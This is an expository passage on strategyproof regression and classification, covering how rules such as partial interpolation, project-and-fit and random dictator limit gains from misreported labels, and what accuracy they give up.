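The rule must draw more sources to remove the incentive to lie. Suppose sources care about absolute error and one of them changes its report by δ. If the rule draws that source, its error rises from 0 to δ. If not, the source can still influence the part of the model that the drawn reports don't determine. Huang and colleagues show that, when the rule draws b sources to fit d coefficients, the probability of being drawn is (b/d)·τᵢ and the source's expected influence when it isn't drawn is ((d − b)/d)·τᵢ. The expected loss from lying is at least as large as the expected gain when b ≥ d − b, so drawing half as many sources as there are coefficients is enough. If d is odd, the rule chooses between the two whole numbers nearest d/2 with equal probability.

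For example, the middle source on the three-source line got its true value of 0 under least squares by reporting −3. Under partial interpolation with b = 1, if it reports honestly, its prediction is 0 when the rule draws it and 1.2 otherwise, so its expected error is 5/6 × 1.2 = 1. If it reports −3, its prediction is −3 when the rule draws it and 0.6 otherwise, so its expected error is 1/6 × 3 + 5/6 × 0.6, which is also 1.

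With b at or around d/2, the ratio is 2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1), where ⌈d/2⌉ means d/2 rounded up. It stays below 2 for any number of coefficients:

| Free coefficients d | Best ratio if sources care about absolute error | Best ratio if sources care about squared error, and for all deterministic rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 101 |

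No rule that is strategyproof in expectation for absolute error can improve on the middle column. To prove this, Huang and colleagues take d + 1 sources whose inputs force the predictions to add up to zero. If the true labels add up to t, the errors must also add up to t. Least squares spreads this total evenly across the sources, so an accurate rule has to make its predictions slightly too low for many of them.

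Suppose the prediction for a source is too low. If the source's true label were lower by a small amount h, it could get the same prediction by reporting the higher label, and its error would be h smaller than at the higher label. Strategyproofness requires an honest report to do at least as well, so the source's expected error must rise by at least h from the lower label to the higher one. The more predictions are too low, the faster the total absolute error must grow with t. A ratio below the one in the table would make the total error grow faster than the accuracy guarantee allows.

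### Why randomisation fails for squared error

If sources care about squared error, the best ratio goes back to d + 1. The case of two sources and a constant model shows why. Suppose the sources' true values are 0 and u, and the rule responds only to the gap between the reports. Let m be the expected result. On average, the result is u − m too low for the upper source and m too high for the lower source.

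If the upper source's true value rises slightly, its expected squared loss grows at the rate 2(u − m). Its report changes too, but this has no first-order effect because an honest report already minimizes its expected loss. If the lower source's true value falls slightly, its expected loss grows at the rate 2m. As the gap widens, the combined loss therefore grows at the rate 2(u − m) + 2m = 2u, which does not depend on m. The combined loss is 0 when the sources agree, because any rule with a finite ratio must then return the value they share. At a gap of u, the combined loss must therefore be u².

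For the true values 2 and 0, the total is 4, twice the minimum of 2, and no lottery can change it. Huang and colleagues remove the assumption about gaps by averaging over many shifted copies of the data. They extend the argument to d + 1 sources, where the total is d + 1 times the minimum. The proof also covers deterministic and universally strategyproof rules, because a rule that is strategyproof for every draw is also strategyproof in expectation for squared error.

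Under absolute error, the corresponding growth rate depends only on whether the result is too high or too low, so a lottery can improve the guarantee. Squared error is the only exception among losses that are powers of the error. For every other positive power, Huang and colleagues give a lottery that beats d + 1. It draws two complete fits independently and returns a mixture of them or, for powers below 1, sometimes one of the two fits. The improvement can be small. With cubed errors and ten coefficients, the guarantee falls from 11 to about 10.1, and nobody has shown whether that is the best possible.

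These results have limited use when the designer doesn't know how sources judge errors. A rater won't usually know whether a miss of 2 is twice or four times as bad as a miss of 1. If the designer guesses wrong, the lottery can reward lying, as it did for source A. The weighted absolute-loss rule only requires each source to prefer predictions closer to its true value, whether they are too high or too low.

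### What the ratio says about ordinary data

The worst case is a poor guide to typical performance. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) studies strategyproof ways to estimate a population mean from a sample. For normally distributed values, the median's mean squared error is about π/2, or 1.57, times that of the sample mean, but both errors are small in a large sample. With 100 sources, using the median instead of the mean adds only about 0.6% to the total squared error over the sources, although in the worst case it can double that total.

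Partial interpolation doesn't improve on ordinary data in this way. The Feldman–Wilf ratio is exactly 1.5 for every set of true values. Dereziński and Warmuth prove that the ratio for b = d is exactly d + 1 whatever the labels, provided that any d sources are enough to determine a model. The proof for smaller b also gives an exact ratio when every set of b sources has some chance of selection. On well-behaved data, the lottery with the better guarantee can therefore be much less accurate than the deterministic rule. The ratio is also an average over draws, but the lottery produces only one model. On the three-source line, one draw in six gives three times the minimum error.

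The median comes close to its worst-case error ratio when sources split into two camps of nearly equal size. If 50 sources have the true value 0 and 51 have the value 1, the median returns 1 and its squared error is 1.98 times the minimum. Such a split is plausible on contested questions. In the earlier 70–30 example, the median's ratio is lower, at 1.43, but still above the manipulated mean's 1.12.

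Measuring lost accuracy as a ratio can rank rules differently from measuring the size of the errors. For values between 0 and 1, the median with equally spaced phantoms gives the same result as the equilibrium of the mean, so its ratio can also reach 100 with 100 sources, even when every error is tiny. By that measure it is far worse than the ordinary median. Caragiannis and colleagues instead use the mean squared distance from the population mean. In large samples, under the least favourable distribution, this approaches 1/4 for the ordinary median and 1/16 for the best strategyproof rules. The median with equally spaced phantoms is one of these best rules, since in a large population its result is never more than 1/4 from the mean.

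The ratio is the better standard for a designer who needs near-perfect accuracy when the sources almost agree. A designer who mainly wants to avoid large mistakes, and knows the range of the values, has good reason to prefer the phantoms.

The benchmark covers only the sources' own labels, so it does not directly bound errors on new inputs. A low ratio also does not guarantee a good fit, since even the best linear model may fit badly. Chen and colleagues left open how efficient strategyproof regression is when the data come from an underlying distribution, which is the question that matters most for prediction.

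Huang and colleagues' guarantees also apply only to linear models and to sources with one label each; sources with many labels need different rules, with different ratios. The randomised rules require unrestricted coefficients, because the model must be able to match whatever the drawn sources report. If a designer restricts a constant model to values between 0 and 1 and the rule draws a source that reports 5, no permitted model can match that report. The weighted absolute-loss rule still works with restricted coefficients, but whether a randomised rule can beat it there is an open problem. How much accuracy strategyproofness gives up for neural networks is also an open problem.

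## Regression when each source reports many labels

Many sources supply more than one label. A store manager requests many items, and a search rater scores many pages. Such a source cares about its average error over all its labels.

Dekel and colleagues study this case with absolute loss for both the sources and the designer, so their approximation ratios compare total absolute errors, not the squared errors of the previous section.

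### How absolute loss starts to reward lying

In their example, the model is a constant, source A has the labels 1, 1 and 0, and source B has 0, 0 and 1. Every constant from 0 to 1 has a total error of 3, and the tie-break picks 0. A's average error is then 2/3. If A reports 1, 1 and 1 instead, four of the six reported labels are 1, so the learner returns 1 and A's average error on its true labels falls to 1/3.

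No other tie-break solves the problem. If it picked 1, B could gain in the same way by reporting 0, 0 and 0. If it picked anything in between, both sources could gain.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which covers sources with one label each. A's lie raises the error on its 0 label from 0 to 1, but A has three labels, and the lie lowers the total error on the other two by more than that.

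### Project-and-fit

A gained by replacing its labels with its own favourite constant. Dekel and colleagues propose a rule, project-and-fit, that does this for every source:

1. For each source, find the model with the smallest absolute loss on that source's labels alone.
2. Replace the source's labels with that model's predictions.
3. Pool the new labels and return the model with the smallest absolute loss on them.

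In the example, the rule changes A's labels to 1, 1, 1 and B's to 0, 0, 0, then returns 0 because of the tie-break. A still has an average error of 2/3, but it can't reduce this by misreporting, because the rule already exaggerates A's labels. The revelation principle works in the same way.

For constant models, a source's favourite is the median of its labels, and its error never falls as the model moves further from that median. The rule replaces each label with its source's favourite and returns the median of these new labels. If the result is below source A's favourite, A's new labels are already above the result. A can change the result only by reporting a favourite below it, which lowers the result and moves it further from A's true favourite.

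A similar argument covers coalitions. A coalition can raise the result only if at least one member whose favourite is at or below the result reports a higher favourite, and that member ends up worse off. But this assumes that each source has only one favourite, which may not be true if it has an even number of labels. Suppose A's labels are 0 and 2, and B's are 2 and 2. Every constant from 0 to 2 gives A an average error of 1. The tie-break makes 0 A's favourite, and the rule returns 0. If A reports 2 and 2, the rule returns 2, which cuts B's error from 2 to 0 and leaves A's at 1.

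Dekel and colleagues call the rule group-strategyproof without restricting the number of labels, but the rule does not meet their definition in this example. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, prove group strategyproofness for constant models when every source has an odd number of labels. With even numbers, the rule is still strategyproof for sources acting alone.

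Project-and-fit also works for lines through the origin with one input variable. The error of the line y = ax at a point (x, y) is |ax − y| = |x| · |a − y/x|, so each label acts as a vote for the slope y/x with weight |x|. For example, a source with the points (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 2) votes for the slopes 3, 1 and 0.5 with weights 1, 2 and 4. Its favourite slope is the weighted median, 0.5. The inputs are public, so no source can change its weights, and the argument for constants also applies to slopes.

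### Why the error is at most three times the minimum

Let a be the constant that project-and-fit returns, a* the best constant for the N true labels, and d the distance between a and a*. Suppose a is below a*. The proof has two steps.

1. At least a quarter of the true labels are at or below a. Since a is the median of the new labels, at least half of those are at or below a. They belong to sources whose own median is at or below a, so at least half of those sources' true labels are too.

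2. Let q be the share of true labels at or below a. Each of these labels is at least d away from a*, so the minimum total error is at least qdN. Moving the model from a* to a reduces the error on each of them by d and raises the error on any other label by at most d. The total therefore rises by at most (1 − 2q)dN, and the ratio is at most 1 + (1 − 2q)/q = (1 − q)/q. For q = 1/4, this is 3, and a larger q gives a smaller bound.

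The ratio can come close to 3. Suppose A has 51 labels of 0 and 50 of 1, while all 101 of B's labels are 1. The rule changes all of A's labels to 0, and the tie-break again picks 0. The total error is 151, compared with 51 for the constant 1, so the ratio is 2.96. Taking medians in two stages has the same weakness as an election by districts, where a party can win half the districts with little more than a quarter of the votes.

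### Why no strategyproof rule can do better

Dekel and colleagues also prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee a ratio below 3, even with two sources. Their proof gives each source 2t − 1 labels.

First, suppose all of A's labels are at one value and all of B's are at another, 1 apart. A rule with a finite ratio can't return anything outside this range, so the result is within 1/2 of one of the two values. Suppose it is A's. If B's labels then move further from A's, doubling the gap, the new result can't be closer to B's old value than the previous result was, or B could have gained by reporting the new labels when the old ones were true. The new result must be within 1/2 of A's value or of B's new value. Repeating this makes the gap D as large as needed, while the result stays within 1/2 of one end.

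Suppose the result is near A's value and t − 1 of A's labels change to B's value. A's favourite stays the same, because t of its 2t − 1 labels haven't changed. The result can't move away from that favourite, or A could bring it back by reporting the old labels. It can't move closer either, or a source whose true labels were the old ones could gain by reporting the new ones.

Now 3t − 2 labels are at B's value and only t are at A's, but the result is still near A's value. The total error is about (3t − 2)D, while the best constant has an error of tD, so the ratio approaches 3 as t and D grow. For t = 51, the ratio is close to 151/51, as in the last example.

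### Where project-and-fit fails

The rule stops being strategyproof when the model is a line with both a slope and an intercept. Dekel and colleagues show this with four points. Source A has (0, 0) and (4, 1), and source B has (1, 1) and (2, 0). A line can fit either source's two points exactly, so the first two steps change nothing. The rule then returns y = x/4, the line with the smallest total absolute error. If B reports (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), three of the four points lie on y = 1, and the rule returns that line, which reduces B's total error on its true points from 1.25 to 1.

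| Input x | Source | True label | Prediction with honest reports | Prediction after B's lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | B | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lie raises B's error at x = 2 by 0.5 but lowers it at x = 1 by 0.75, so B's average error falls from 5/8 to 1/2. Replacing a source's labels with its favourite model left it nothing to gain by exaggerating when the models were constants, but when they are lines, B can still gain by reporting a line that isn't its favourite.

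### The dictatorship conjecture

Dekel and colleagues suspect that no better rule exists. They conjecture that for linear models with two or more coefficients and at least three labels per source, every strategyproof rule that can return every model is a dictatorship. A rule must be able to return every model to have a finite approximation ratio, so if the conjecture is true, only dictatorships can be strategyproof and have a finite ratio.

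Their evidence comes from voting theory. Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, study voters who choose a point in a space with several coordinates. Each voter has an ideal point and always prefers to move straight towards it. The results depend on whether preferences are separable, meaning that a voter's ranking of the values for one coordinate doesn't depend on the values of the other coordinates.

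If preferences are separable, a strategyproof rule that can return every point must choose each coordinate with its own one-dimensional strategyproof rule, such as the median. But if voters may have even slightly non-separable preferences, the only such rules are dictatorships. Border and Jordan prove this for quadratic preferences, in which a voter's loss may include a small product term linking two coordinates.

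They explain the result with two voters and two coordinates, u and v. Suppose A chooses u and B chooses v, which is strategyproof for separable preferences. Let A's loss be u² + v² + 0.2uv, so its ideal point is (0, 0). For a given v, A's best u is −0.1v, and a strategyproof rule has to give A that value, or A would lie to get it. B can therefore influence u through its choice of v. If B's ideal point is (1, 1) and its loss is (u − 1)² + (v − 1)², reporting honestly gives B the point (−0.1, 1) and a loss of 1.21. Asking for v = 0.89 instead raises u slightly and cuts B's loss to about 1.20, which violates strategyproofness because B gains by lying, even if only a little.

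Preferences over regression coefficients generally aren't separable. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, a source wants the prediction at x = 1 to be 0. It prefers an intercept of 1 to an intercept of 2 when the slope is −1, but has the opposite preference when the slope is −2.

The theorem still doesn't prove the conjecture, because sources with absolute loss don't have quadratic preferences. Public inputs also limit how a source's preferences can vary. Border and Jordan left open the related question of whether dictatorships result only because voters link the coordinates in different ways, or also because the rule has to allow for the many ways each voter might link them.

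The conjecture is too broad as stated. It fails when a model has one coefficient per region and every label concerns a single region. Such a model fits a separate constant in each region, so a designer can run project-and-fit in each one. No source can then gain by lying in any region, the ratio stays at 3, and there is no dictator. The conjecture can therefore hold only for inputs that combine variables, as in fitting an ordinary line.

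*Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (2023) cites a more general theorem for voters whose loss is the distance from their ideal point, as measured by a norm. Taking the median of each coordinate is strategyproof exactly when the norm is orthant-monotonic, meaning that bringing one coordinate closer to its ideal value never makes the voter worse off. The regional model meets this condition, but a general line can fail it because an intercept that is too low may compensate for a slope that is too high.

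Requiring group strategyproofness leaves even fewer rules. *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (2018) considers two sources in a space with at least two dimensions, where each source wants the chosen point to be close to its own location. Any deterministic rule that is group-strategyproof and chooses a location whenever both sources report it must be a dictatorship.

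Nobody appears to have published a proof or refutation of the conjecture for inputs that combine variables. Huang and colleagues still listed a complete description of the strategyproof rules as an open problem in September 2026, even when each source reports only one label. Researchers have proved a comparable dictatorship result for classification, which the next section covers.

Dekel and colleagues show that the ratio for dictatorship has no upper limit. Suppose A has labels of 0 at x = 0 and x = 0.01, while B has labels of 1 at x = 1 and x = 1.01. A's favourite line is y = 0 and B's is y = 1. Each line misses the other source's two labels by 1, so its average error over the four labels is 0.5. The line y = x has an average error of only 0.005, so a dictatorship's error is 100 times as large. Moving each source's two points closer together raises the ratio further. Choosing the dictator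 at random doesn't help, because both lines have the same error. Some of the huge ratios for least squares came from tiny errors, but here the dictator's line misses half the labels by the full distance between 0 and 1.

Therefore, no known strategyproof rule fits a general line with a finite ratio unless payments are possible, as a later section explains.

### From a sample to everything a source cares about

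So far, each source has cared only about the inputs it labelled. In the full learning game, it cares about a whole distribution of inputs, from which the designer draws only a sample.

An unlucky sample can give a source a reason to lie. Suppose the model is a constant, and a source believes that 30% of the inputs it cares about should have the label 1 and the rest 0, so it prefers the constant 0. If the designer draws only three inputs, there is a 22% chance that at least two have the label 1. Project-and-fit would then treat 1 as the source's preferred constant, and the source could gain by reporting 0 for all three.

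A larger sample limits this gain. The theorem assumes that, for every source and every model in the class, the average error on the sample is within ε/2 of the average error on the source's distribution. Any rule that is strategyproof on the sample is then ε-strategyproof on the distribution. Under such a rule, a lie can't lower the source's error on the sample. The honest model's error on the distribution is at most ε/2 above its sample error, and the error of the model produced by the lie is at most ε/2 below its sample error, so the source can gain at most ε by lying.

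A rule's accuracy guarantee on the sample also extends to its true average error, with a similar small loss. Balkanski and Zhu show that if a rule has approximation ratio α on the sample, its true average error is at most α times the minimum plus (α + 1)ε/2. For project-and-fit, the extra term is 2ε. Dekel and colleagues state this term as ε, but their assumptions guarantee that only for α = 1.

For a class of limited complexity, the number of labels needed from each source is on the order of log(n/δ)/ε², where n is the number of sources and δ is the accepted chance that some sample is unrepresentative. For constant models and labels between 0 and 1, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample's distribution can differ from the true one, shows that 2·ln(2n/δ)/ε² labels per source are enough. With 100 sources and δ = 1%, about 2,000 labels per source are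 enough for ε = 0.1, and about 8,000 for ε = 0.05. With 10,000 sources and the same δ, about 2,900 per source are enough for ε = 0.1.

Adding sources therefore raises the requirement only slightly, but it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed from each source, because each sample has to represent its source's own interests. A professional rater might supply 2,000 labels, but an occasional contributor won't. The theorem also requires a rule that is already strategyproof on the sample. Project-and-fit is such a rule, without payments, for constant functions and lines through the origin, but a search engine's ranking function is far more complex.

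### Adding an outside prediction

A designer often knows something besides what the sources report. For example, a retailer can forecast demand from past sales before asking its store managers. Balkanski and Zhu study rules that receive such a forecast, which they call advice, in the form of a suggested model. They judge a rule by two numbers:

- its consistency, which is its approximation ratio when the advice is the best model for the true labels;
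- its robustness, which is its approximation ratio however bad the advice is.

For constant models, their rule starts like project-and-fit, by replacing each source's labels with their median. It then adds copies of the advice to the pooled labels and returns the median of everything. The designer chooses a number γ between 0 and 2, and the rule adds (2 − γ)/(2 + γ) copies per label. A smaller γ gives the advice more weight. The consistency is 1 + γ and the robustness is 1 + 4/γ:

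| γ | Copies of the advice per label | Ratio with perfect advice | Ratio with any advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.1 | 41 |

With γ = 2, the rule ignores the advice and is the same as project-and-fit. For smaller γ, the copies act like Moulin's phantoms and don't depend on the reports, so the rule remains strategyproof.

Both guarantees follow from the earlier bound (1 − q)/q, where q is the share of true labels at or beyond the result, on the side away from the best constant. Let λ be the number of copies of the advice per label. The result is the median of (1 + λ)N values, so at least (1 + λ)N/2 of them are at or beyond it. If the advice is the best constant and the result is different, none of these values are copies of the advice, so they are all relabelled points. At least half as many true labels are at or beyond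 the result, so q is at least (1 + λ)/4. If the advice is wrong, up to λN of the values may be copies, so q is at least (1 − λ)/4. Substituting λ = (2 − γ)/(2 + γ) gives a bound of 1 + γ when the advice is the best constant and 1 + 4/γ when it is wrong.

Bad advice can greatly increase the rule's error. Suppose γ = 1 and three sources, A, B and C, have 101 labels each. A has 51 ones and 50 zeros, and B and C have only zeros. The advice is 1. After relabelling, the rule has 101 ones and 202 zeros, and it adds 101 copies of the advice. Balkanski and Zhu break the resulting tie upwards, so the rule returns 1, with a total error of 252. Project-and-fit would have returned 0, with a total error of 51, so the ratio is 4.94.

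Balkanski and Zhu prove that this trade-off is the best possible for deterministic strategyproof rules when the model is a constant with a sufficiently high upper limit. A rule with a consistency of 1 + γ can't guarantee a robustness below 1 + 4/γ, except by an amount that shrinks to zero as the number of sources and the upper limit grow.

Real advice is rarely perfect, so a third guarantee may be more useful. Let η be the distance between the advice and the best constant, divided by the best constant's average error. The ratio is then at most 1 + γ + η, because moving the advice moves the result by no more than the same distance. The bound of 1 + 4/γ also still holds. Suppose the best constant misses the managers' true needs by 10 coats on average, and the retailer's forecast is 5 coats from that constant. Then η = 0.5, and with γ = 0.5 the ratio is at most 2. For this γ, the guarantee is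 lower than project-and-fit's 3 as long as the forecast is less than 15 coats from the best constant.

The advice thus improves only accuracy, since the sources had no reason to lie even without it. It must not depend on their reports, or they could gain by lying. If the retailer based its forecast on the managers' earlier requests, a manager could inflate this week's request to raise next week's advice.

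The same rule and guarantees extend to lines through the origin, but advice is unlikely to help with general lines. For any fixed advice, a rule that uses it is an ordinary strategyproof rule. If the dictatorship conjecture holds for these inputs, a deterministic rule with finite robustness must be a dictatorship, and dictatorships can be arbitrarily inaccurate.

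## Strategyproof classification

The dictatorship conjecture for regression remains open, but researchers have settled the corresponding question for classification. In classification, a source's loss is the share of its examples that the classifier labels differently from the source. With only two categories, a source can't exaggerate by reporting a more extreme value, but it can still gain by giving false labels to examples that it is willing to see misclassified.

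### Choosing between two classifiers

*Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) takes its simplest case from a committee of teaching assistants at the Hebrew University. Each member represents a department and announces how many of its assistants support a strike and how many oppose it. The committee follows the larger total. In learning terms, each assistant is an example, each representative is a source, and the only two classifiers label everyone "strike" or everyone "no strike".

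Suppose 40 economics assistants support a strike and 60 oppose it, while 65 history assistants support it and 25 oppose it. With honest reports, the count is 105 to 85 in favor of a strike. If the economics representative instead reports that all 100 economics assistants oppose it, the count becomes 125 to 65 against, and there is no strike, as most economics assistants wanted.

Counting votes would be strategyproof if each representative spoke for one person, because a false vote only helps the other side. It can fail when a source holds several labels. Meir and colleagues' projected majority rule therefore applies the same exaggeration to every department, counting each as unanimous for its majority view, and then follows the larger total. Here the totals are 100 against and 90 for, so there is no strike and economics has nothing to gain by lying.

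This rule is project-and-fit with labels of 0 and 1. Its approximation ratio is again 3, because at least a quarter of all assistants must support its decision. As in regression, it is also group-strategyproof if every source has an odd number of labels.

To show that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower ratio, Meir and colleagues compare three cases. With 101 assistants in each department, they are:

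| Case | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 for | 50 for, 51 against |
| 2 | 101 for | 101 against |
| 3 | 51 for, 50 against | 101 against |

A prefers a strike in every case, and B never does. Cases 1 and 2 differ only in B's labels, so a strategyproof rule must make the same decision in both. Otherwise B could submit whichever labels prevent the strike. Cases 2 and 3 differ only in A's labels, so the rule must decide those two alike as well. If it chooses a strike in all three cases, it is wrong for 151 assistants in case 3, where choosing no strike would be wrong for 51. If it chooses no strike, it is wrong for 151 in case 1, where choosing a strike would be wrong for 51. Either way, the rule makes 2.96 times as many errors as the better decision in one of the cases, and this ratio approaches 3 as the departments grow.

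A lottery can lower the ratio, but only to 2. By the same argument, the probability of a strike must be equal in all three cases. If that probability is at least 1/2, the expected number of wrong labels in case 3 is at least 101, or 1.98 times the minimum. If it is below 1/2, the same bound holds in case 1.

The obvious lottery, which draws a department with probability proportional to its size and follows its majority, can produce more than twice the minimum number of errors in expectation. Suppose one department of 101 assistants has 51 for a strike and 50 against, and two others of the same size are wholly against. Calling off the strike is wrong for 51 assistants, the minimum, while holding it is wrong for 252. The lottery gives a one-in-three chance of a strike, so it makes 118 errors in expectation, or 2.31 times the minimum. Meir and colleagues instead add up the sizes of the departments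 on each side and make the probabilities proportional to the squares of these totals. The totals here are 101 for and 202 against, so the chance of a strike falls to one in five and the ratio to 1.79.

Squaring works for a reason that takes a few lines of algebra. Let w be the share of labels held by sources that favour the better decision, and r the share of labels that this decision gets wrong. Every other source disagrees with it on at least half of its labels, so r is at least (1 − w)/2. The worse decision gets a share 1 − r wrong, which is therefore at most r(1 + w)/(1 − w). The lottery's expected error is

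[w²r + (1 − w)²(1 − r)] / [w² + (1 − w)²] ≤ r / [w² + (1 − w)²] ≤ 2r.

The last step holds because w² + (1 − w)² is never below 1/2.

### Sources that label the same inputs

Most learners choose from far more than two classifiers. Meir and colleagues get useful guarantees for any hypothesis class by assuming shared inputs, meaning that all sources label the same examples and care about them equally. Their example is a company that wants a spam filter for its internal mail. Managers review the last 1,000 messages to the "all employees" list and mark each as work-related or spam. The head of research thinks 90% of the Sales department's messages are worthless but marks every Sales message as spam. The head of Sales expects this and marks them all as work-related.

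If the company only had to sort these 1,000 messages, it could take a majority vote on each one, which would be strategyproof and minimise the total number of errors. But the filter has to handle future mail, so the company must pick it from a limited class, and a label on one message can then change how the filter classifies another.

With three filters to choose from, deterministic rules already fail. Balkanski and Zhu give an example with nine emails, where the filter can deliver all of them, only the last three, or none:

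| Emails the manager wants | Errors if all delivered | Errors if only 7–9 delivered | Errors if none delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 1–6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 5–9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 7–9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 3–6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| none | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The six rows cover every possible ranking of the three filters, so choosing a filter for managers with these labels is the same as an election with three candidates. For the ratio to be finite, the rule must choose any filter that matches everyone's labels perfectly. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof rule must then always choose the top-ranked filter of one fixed manager. If that manager wants all nine emails and the other n − 1 want none, the rule makes 9(n − 1) errors, while the minimum is 9. With 50 managers, that is 49 times the minimum.

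The restriction on preferences that makes the median strategyproof in regression does not hold here, because labels on a few emails can express any ranking. Choosing the classifier that best fits the labels of the source with the greatest weight has a ratio of at most 2n − 1, and for arbitrary classes no deterministic strategyproof rule can improve on that by more than a constant factor. Meir and colleagues add that the ratio grows with n even when each source has a classifier that fits its labels perfectly.

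### Drawing a source by lot

In classification, the random dictator rule picks one of the n sources uniformly at random and returns the classifier that best fits that source's labels. No source can gain by lying about its labels, even after learning which source was picked.

This example compares the rule with counting errors. Suppose a filter ranks five emails by number of links and delivers those with the fewest, up to some cutoff. Manager A wants emails 4 and 5, B wants emails 1 and 2, and C wants all except email 3.

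| Emails delivered | A's errors | B's errors | C's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 1–2 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 1–3 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 1–4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 1–5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

Empirical risk minimisation delivers the first two emails and makes 6 errors in total. If C falsely marks email 3 as work-related, the filter delivers all five and C's errors fall from 2 to 1. B can reply by marking everything as spam, and then the filter delivers nothing and the true total is 8. The random dictator rule delivers none, two or all five emails with equal probability. Its expected total is (8 + 6 + 7)/3 = 7, or 1.17 times the minimum.

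The general bound follows from the triangle inequality. Let d(a, b) be the share of inputs on which labelings a and b differ. If a and c differ on an input, any third labeling b must differ from at least one of them there, so d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c). Let yᵢ be source i's labels, cᵢ its favourite classifier, and c* the classifier with the smallest average error, r*. Let rᵢ = d(c*, yᵢ) be source i's error under c*.

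1. Source i likes cᵢ at least as much as c*, so d(cᵢ, yᵢ) ≤ rᵢ. By the triangle inequality, d(cᵢ, c*) ≤ d(cᵢ, yᵢ) + d(yᵢ, c*) ≤ 2rᵢ.
2. If the rule draws source i, any other source j has an error of d(cᵢ, yⱼ) ≤ d(cᵢ, c*) + d(c*, yⱼ) ≤ 2rᵢ + rⱼ.
3. Averaging over all n² pairs of a drawn source and an affected source, the n pairs in which they coincide contribute at most r*/n. The others contribute at most 3r*(n − 1)/n. The sum is (3 − 2/n)r*.

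For three managers, the bound is 2.33. If each source has a classifier that fits its labels perfectly, cᵢ and yᵢ agree on every input. The drawn source then has no errors, so the bound in step 2 drops to rᵢ + rⱼ, which gives a ratio of 2 − 2/n.

Sources can also have unequal weights, as when one manager represents a larger department. Drawing them in proportion to their weights wᵢ raises the bound to 3 − 2w, where w is the smallest weight. Meir and colleagues restore the bound of 3 − 2/n by drawing source i with probability proportional to wᵢ/(1 − wᵢ), which favours heavy sources more strongly. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the guarantee improves from 2.8 to 1.22. A different formula is better for perfectly fitted labels, but the designer must choose the formula before seeing the labels, because a choice that depended on them would give sources a reason to lie.

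Coalitions are harder to deter from misreporting than individuals. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (Caragiannis, LeGrand and colleagues, 2024) considers classifiers that must accept a fixed number of inputs and reject at least two. No group-strategyproof rule has a finite approximation ratio in this setting, and ties can prevent even a dictatorship from being group-strategyproof. Suppose a filter must deliver exactly two of four emails, the dictator wants 1, 2 and 3, and the tie-break picks 1 and 2. The dictator can help a colleague who prefers 3 to 2 by asking for only 1 and 3, and is no worse off.

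### Why no lottery can guarantee less

Meir, Almagor and colleagues (2011) prove in *Tight Bounds for Strategyproof Classification* that 3 − 2/n is the best ratio any strategyproof lottery can guarantee for arbitrary classes. Their proof uses many inputs of three kinds, such as Sales, Personnel and IT emails, and three classifiers that each accept exactly one kind. They consider only managers who want every email of one kind, none of another, and some share of the third.

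Such a manager's ranking of the filters depends only on which kind is which. The share for the mixed kind determines only how strongly the manager prefers one filter to another. The first step of the proof is to show that a strategyproof rule must ignore this share. Comparing three different shares shows that if the lottery depended on the share, a manager with one of them would gain by reporting another.

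The rule therefore responds only to rankings, so it is a randomized voting scheme. Gibbard's 1977 theorem implies that it must be a lottery over dictators and schemes in which only two fixed filters can win. The two-filter schemes can have almost no probability, because they make far too many errors when everybody nearly agrees on the third filter. The rule is thus close to a random dictator rule, though it may draw some managers more often than others.

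At least one manager, A, then has a probability of 1/n or more. Suppose there are 100 emails of each kind and three managers. A wants all the Personnel emails and 99 of the Sales emails. B and C want all the Sales emails and one Personnel email.

| Filter delivers | A's errors | B's errors | C's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales only | 101 | 1 | 1 | 103 |
| Personnel only | 99 | 199 | 199 | 497 |

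A narrowly prefers the Personnel filter, which performs very badly for B and C. Drawing each manager with probability 1/3 gives an expected 234 errors, 2.28 times the minimum. With more emails of each kind, the ratio approaches 2.33, and drawing A more often raises it. For finite datasets, the proof needs a mild extra condition, for example that all probabilities are multiples of some fixed unit, as they are on any digital computer.

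Whether 2 − 2/n is also optimal for perfectly fitted labels was still open in the 2012 paper.

### Sources with different inputs

The proof uses the triangle inequality to compare labels on the same inputs, so it fails when each source labels its own examples. Suppose source A has one email and source B has 100, and some filter classifies all 101 correctly. If the rule draws A, it may return any filter that classifies A's email correctly, including one that misclassifies all of B's. The minimum error is zero, so the random dictator rule has no finite approximation ratio.

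*On the limits of dictatorial classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2010) studies this setting for two common classes. Linear separators divide the inputs with a straight line or its higher-dimensional counterpart. Boolean conjunctions accept an input only if it has every feature on a list. For both classes, deterministic strategyproof rules must act as dictatorships on some sets of labels, and their ratio grows with the total number of labels, m. This is worse than growth with the number of sources, because a dictator may hold only a few of the m labels and still overrule the rest.

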